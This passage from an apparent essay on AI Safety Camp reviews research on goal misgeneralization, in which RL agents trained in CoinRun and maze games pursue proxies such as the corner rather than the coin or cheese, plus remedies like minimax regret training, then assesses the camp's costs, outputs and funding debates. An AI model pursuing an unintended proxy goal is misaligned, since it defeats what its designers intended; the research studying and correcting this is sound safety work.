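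One approach lets the agent keep learning after conditions change. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on ordinary levels then practised in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there. It worked out candidate rewards and trained on one of them for another 100,000 steps. The paper reports that the agent then generalized correctly, but unlike the camp team's agents, it could explore the new levels first. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues instead let an agent in the camp team's version of CoinRun ask for help. They did not penalize the agent for asking, and measured its performance at different rates of asking.

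In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to look for the coincidence. They paused training in the cheese maze two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 a description of the game and samples of the agent's play. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It then compared pairs of the agent's attempts in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and the researchers turned its preferences into a new reward for the rest of training.

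This improved results for seven sizes of the cheese region and made no difference for three. It did not help when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because the agent finished its training in the original mazes, where rewarding it for reaching the cheese was still equivalent to rewarding it for reaching the corner. GPT-4 could identify the problem, but the new reward could not correct it in those mazes.

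Krueger returned to the problem as a co-author of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a more general remedy. Its starting point is a weakness of ordinary training, which rewards good average performance. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops that close to the best possible score may well produce such an agent.

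Their alternative concentrates on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. While the agent learns to keep its regret low, a second process, the adversary, picks levels where its regret is high. A corner-seeker has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if this process comes within ε of its ideal solution, the agent's reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

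Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in simplified versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests, plus a new maze with cheese on a dish. With ordinary training, the corner-seeking and key-hoarding agents persisted until about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished the proxy from the intended objective. This figure is more worrying than the one from CoinRun, where they write that 2 percent was enough to prevent the failure, although in the 2021 results it only cut the failures to about a third. All their regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1 percent of the levels made the distinction, and the best method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

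The best method, however, relied on an exact calculation of the highest possible reward on each level, which is available in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. In the keys and chests task, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate that reward from the agent's own best attempts. Chests are scarce in the levels that matter there, so the agent seldom gets a high score by chance, and the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could do.

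If training included no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the adversary usually had none to select. It could still prevent the failure if it could edit ordinary levels to create them, for example by moving the cheese. The designer then doesn't need to know that the cheese and the corner coincide, but does need a simulator that can separate them and a reward that remains correct when they are separated.

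## What the project shows about AI Safety Camp

The organisers of AI Safety Camp put the goal misgeneralization paper first on their list of papers when they appeal to donors, which is fair given its influence. A call for research proposals cited the work, and Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann drew on the idea in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* to argue that advanced systems could end up with goals nobody intended. Other researchers also kept using the team's games, and in one case its trained networks, in their own experiments, which is better evidence of influence than the citations.

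But a camp that has run since 2018 could produce one well-known paper without being much use to most of its teams.

### The other five teams

The 2021 edition had 23 team members, three of them on Koch's team. In AI Safety Camp's report on that edition, his project is the only one of the six with a published paper. One team wanted to make neural networks more modular so that people could study them one part at a time, but it ran out of time before combining its pieces. Sharkey's team got its scene generator working, but the images needed better resolution, and the team found that single neurons responded to several features at once.

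The team working on agents that ask for help got further. Its agent judged each action by a pessimistic estimate, taken from the lower half of the range of possible values. In a small gridworld with cliffs around the edge, the agent gradually stopped consulting its mentor, did better than the mentor (which acted safely but at random), and never fell off. Another team looked for ways to balance several goals without badly sacrificing any, and one of its formulas beat the leading method in a test environment. That work later appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. The team studying shared resources released its code and wrote a retrospective.

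The organisers keep a public list of outputs from camp projects and invite additions. Readers can use it to find what teams finished, but not to work out how many teams finished nothing. Koch's project has three entries, one for the paper, one for the two forum posts and one for Robert Miles's video, so counting entries would also overstate the number of separate projects.

Grants went to different projects. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal by Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, lists about $1.4 million in grants to projects begun at the camp. Of the teams from 2021, the ask-for-help team received $3,000 and the team balancing several goals received $46,000. Koch's team is not on the list. Two of the eleven projects received about two thirds of the money. One of them, which received $305,000, is apparently Ellen's own project on whether advanced AI can be controlled at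 all. A few projects dominate both the papers and the grants.

### What the camp caused

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" thanks the camp's organisers for bringing the authors together, and the camp helped pay for the work. Sharkey's involvement is the strongest evidence of the camp's influence. He was on another team in the same edition and thought of the CoinRun test. Without him, the team might have had only the maze games as examples.

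Much of what went into the project came from outside the camp. Hubinger and Barnett had published designs for two of the experiments in 2019. Koch and Langosco had each thought of the project independently, so either might have pursued it elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for some of the work, and Shah and Hubinger gave advice. Krueger proposed the formal definition after the camp.

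Anyone could have run the experiments designed in 2019, but as far as the team knew nobody had. This suggests that ideas were less scarce than people with a few months free to work on them, whom the camp helped supply. On the other hand, Shah had wanted a demonstration since 2019 and published a wider set of examples with colleagues in 2022, so a convincing one would probably have appeared before long without the camp. The camp most likely affected who produced the first demonstration and when. It can also claim some credit for the CoinRun demonstration in particular, and most of the games that later researchers reused date from the camp preprint.

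The camp did this cheaply. Ellen writes that in 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future, and $35,000 from another funder, SFP. If the organisers spent all of that on the 2021 edition, each team cost about $20,000.

### What the participants did next

Koch was already doing alignment research before the camp, so the camp did not bring him into the field. On his own undated page, he describes a summer fellowship after the project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing large-scale suffering. There he studied what Dennett's intentional stance and the human brain could contribute to understanding agency in AI safety. His team had relied on the intentional stance to say that its agents had goals, so during the fellowship he further explored a question the experiments had left open. When he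 wrote the page, he was applying to PhD programmes to do experimental work on alignment.

Jacob Pfau returned to the camp in 2023 to lead a team. According to AI Safety Camp's report on that edition, his team gave language models number sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. The team then asked each model in a separate context to explain the sequence, and checked whether the explanation matched the model's preferred answer. More capable models were more consistent.

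This resembles the problem in CoinRun, where more than one rule fitted the training levels. Researchers can at least ask a language model which rule it is using, though Pfau's team was unsure how far its answers reflect what it computed. Domenic Rosati, a member of that team, worked at the camp's next edition on protecting language models against harmful retraining, and the resulting paper is now on the organisers' list too.

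Both men kept working on related questions, but that doesn't show what they would have done without the camp.

### Counting new researchers

Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, tried to estimate how many people become AI safety researchers because of the camp. They traced 101 participants from the fourth to sixth editions, which include the 2021 camp, and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. They then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

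They settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. Assuming 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, they estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with the two middle estimates at $12,000 and $30,000.

A survey gave less certain results. Four of the 24 people who replied said the camp was pivotal in their starting alignment research. But only about a tenth of all participants replied, and if nobody else changed course, the rate would be 1.6 percent. At that rate, the same budgets would imply a cost of roughly $38,000 to $190,000 for each person who did. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting one person for a year of AI safety training costs $53,000, so the camp looks like good value on their preferred estimate but may not be on the lowest.

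Under their method, the camp also gets no credit for the goal misgeneralization paper. They excluded camp projects and any follow-up work from their publication counts because they were looking for people who stayed in the field. Someone like Koch, who was already in it, would be unlikely to count as a new researcher however good his 2021 project was. They mention the paper separately among the camp's outputs, but they did not try to judge the quality of any research. A funder who cares mainly about research results would therefore learn little from the cost per researcher.

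The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Yagudin and Arb's other director had both attended the camp, and the organisers could comment on a draft. Holton, who did the investigation, had expected nearly all participants to be already on their way into the field, and was surprised by how many were not. Holton's surprise makes the result a bit more credible, but the assessment had no comparison group of similar people who had not attended.

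In the comments, someone who had just left a job described getting started in alignment through the camp. They said they also joined an online research community and an introductory course, then did two rounds of the mentoring programme MATS and received a grant for independent research. Each of those programmes could reasonably count this person as a success. A commenter speaking for MATS argued that such programmes often speed up people who would have entered the field anyway, which a count of new researchers doesn't measure.

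### Why funders hesitated

By January 2024 the camp was close to shutting down. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers wrote that they were running the ninth edition without funds and would not run a tenth unless donors paid for it.

A critic replied that funders might have had good reasons to stay away. MATS, which places people with established researchers, had become more prestigious and probably drew the best applicants. Only two of the papers the organisers cited were from after 2021, and neither had appeared at a top conference. (One seems to be the journal article by the 2021 team that worked on balancing several goals, which would leave at most one from a later camp.) The critic also doubted Ellen's judgement because he had promoted writing that argued AI could not be controlled, which the critic considered crankery. Ellen defended the argument but admitted that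 he should not have shared some of the writing in such an unpolished state.

Oliver Habryka had a more specific objection, based on his assessment of an upcoming edition, which he thought was the 2023 one, for the Long-Term Future Fund. In a comment reposted under AI Safety Camp's appeal, he wrote that only a small fraction of the projects and their leads had excited him, and that he had recommended against a grant. He felt good about the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but thought the quality of the project leads had fallen markedly.

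The goal misgeneralization paper is limited evidence for the camp's value today, because the camp has since changed how it forms projects. In 2021, participants discussed and chose their proposals together. Later editions recruit people who arrive with a project and then look for a team. Habryka's doubts concern the later system, so a success under the earlier one does not resolve them.

Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp and was then running it with Ellen, replied that the camp was never meant to compete with MATS. MATS depends on a small number of well-known mentors and must turn away people worth training, some of whom the camp can take. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might reduce AI risk and no serious danger of doing harm, because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had come up with yet. She also thought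 papers were a poor measure of the camp, since most of the benefit was in what people learned. One participant told her they regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere, but many others told her how useful it was.

The most persuasive support came from people who described what the camp had changed for them. Lucius Bushnaq, who attended in 2022, wrote under Ellen's later appeal that without the camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and might never have started. His camp project continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A participant from the 2021–22 edition thought that MATS had done more for him and that the camp's projects were of lower quality, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS.

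That comparison seems right to me only in part, since cheapness matters less if one strong project is worth many weak ones.

### The editions of 2025 and 2026

Donations kept the camp going. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the ninth edition ended with 159 participants and a staff of two. The tenth ran from January to April 2025 and received 405 applications for its 32 projects. On his page at the funding site Manifund, Ellen gives the tenth edition's cost as $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. That is about $5,900 per project, less than a third of the rough figure for 2021.

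The projects now vary far more than they did then. In AI Safety Camp's summary of the tenth edition, one team reports handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months to warn people about AI companies. Another studied whether small language models choose a later word in advance and write towards it, or improvise. The model it tested often improvised, even on tasks where earlier work had found planning in other models. The camp therefore still hosts work like that of Koch's team, which could not settle a similar question about its game-playing agents.

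The range of projects worried some donors. Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the pause-AI and stop-AI campaigns that Ellen supports. Ellen answered that the camp ran about five such projects a year and roughly five times as many others. Chris Leong, who had led a project and was grateful for it, wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly, since newcomers may not be able to tell which ones have a plausible route to reducing risk. Linsefors replied that the camp already required projects to have such a route.

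She then stepped back from organising because she was tired of running the same event. The eleventh edition went ahead from January to April 2026. Ellen's appeal for it had raised about $45,000 of the $300,000 he hoped for, just above the $40,000 he had set as the minimum for a full edition.

For the twelfth edition, the organisers sought $126,000 for basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations made by the end of March 2026. Ellen's page lists one donation of $40,000 and a handful of $100 or less. In their appeal, the organisers also promised to check each project's research assumptions more rigorously when people apply, which is close to what Leong had asked for.
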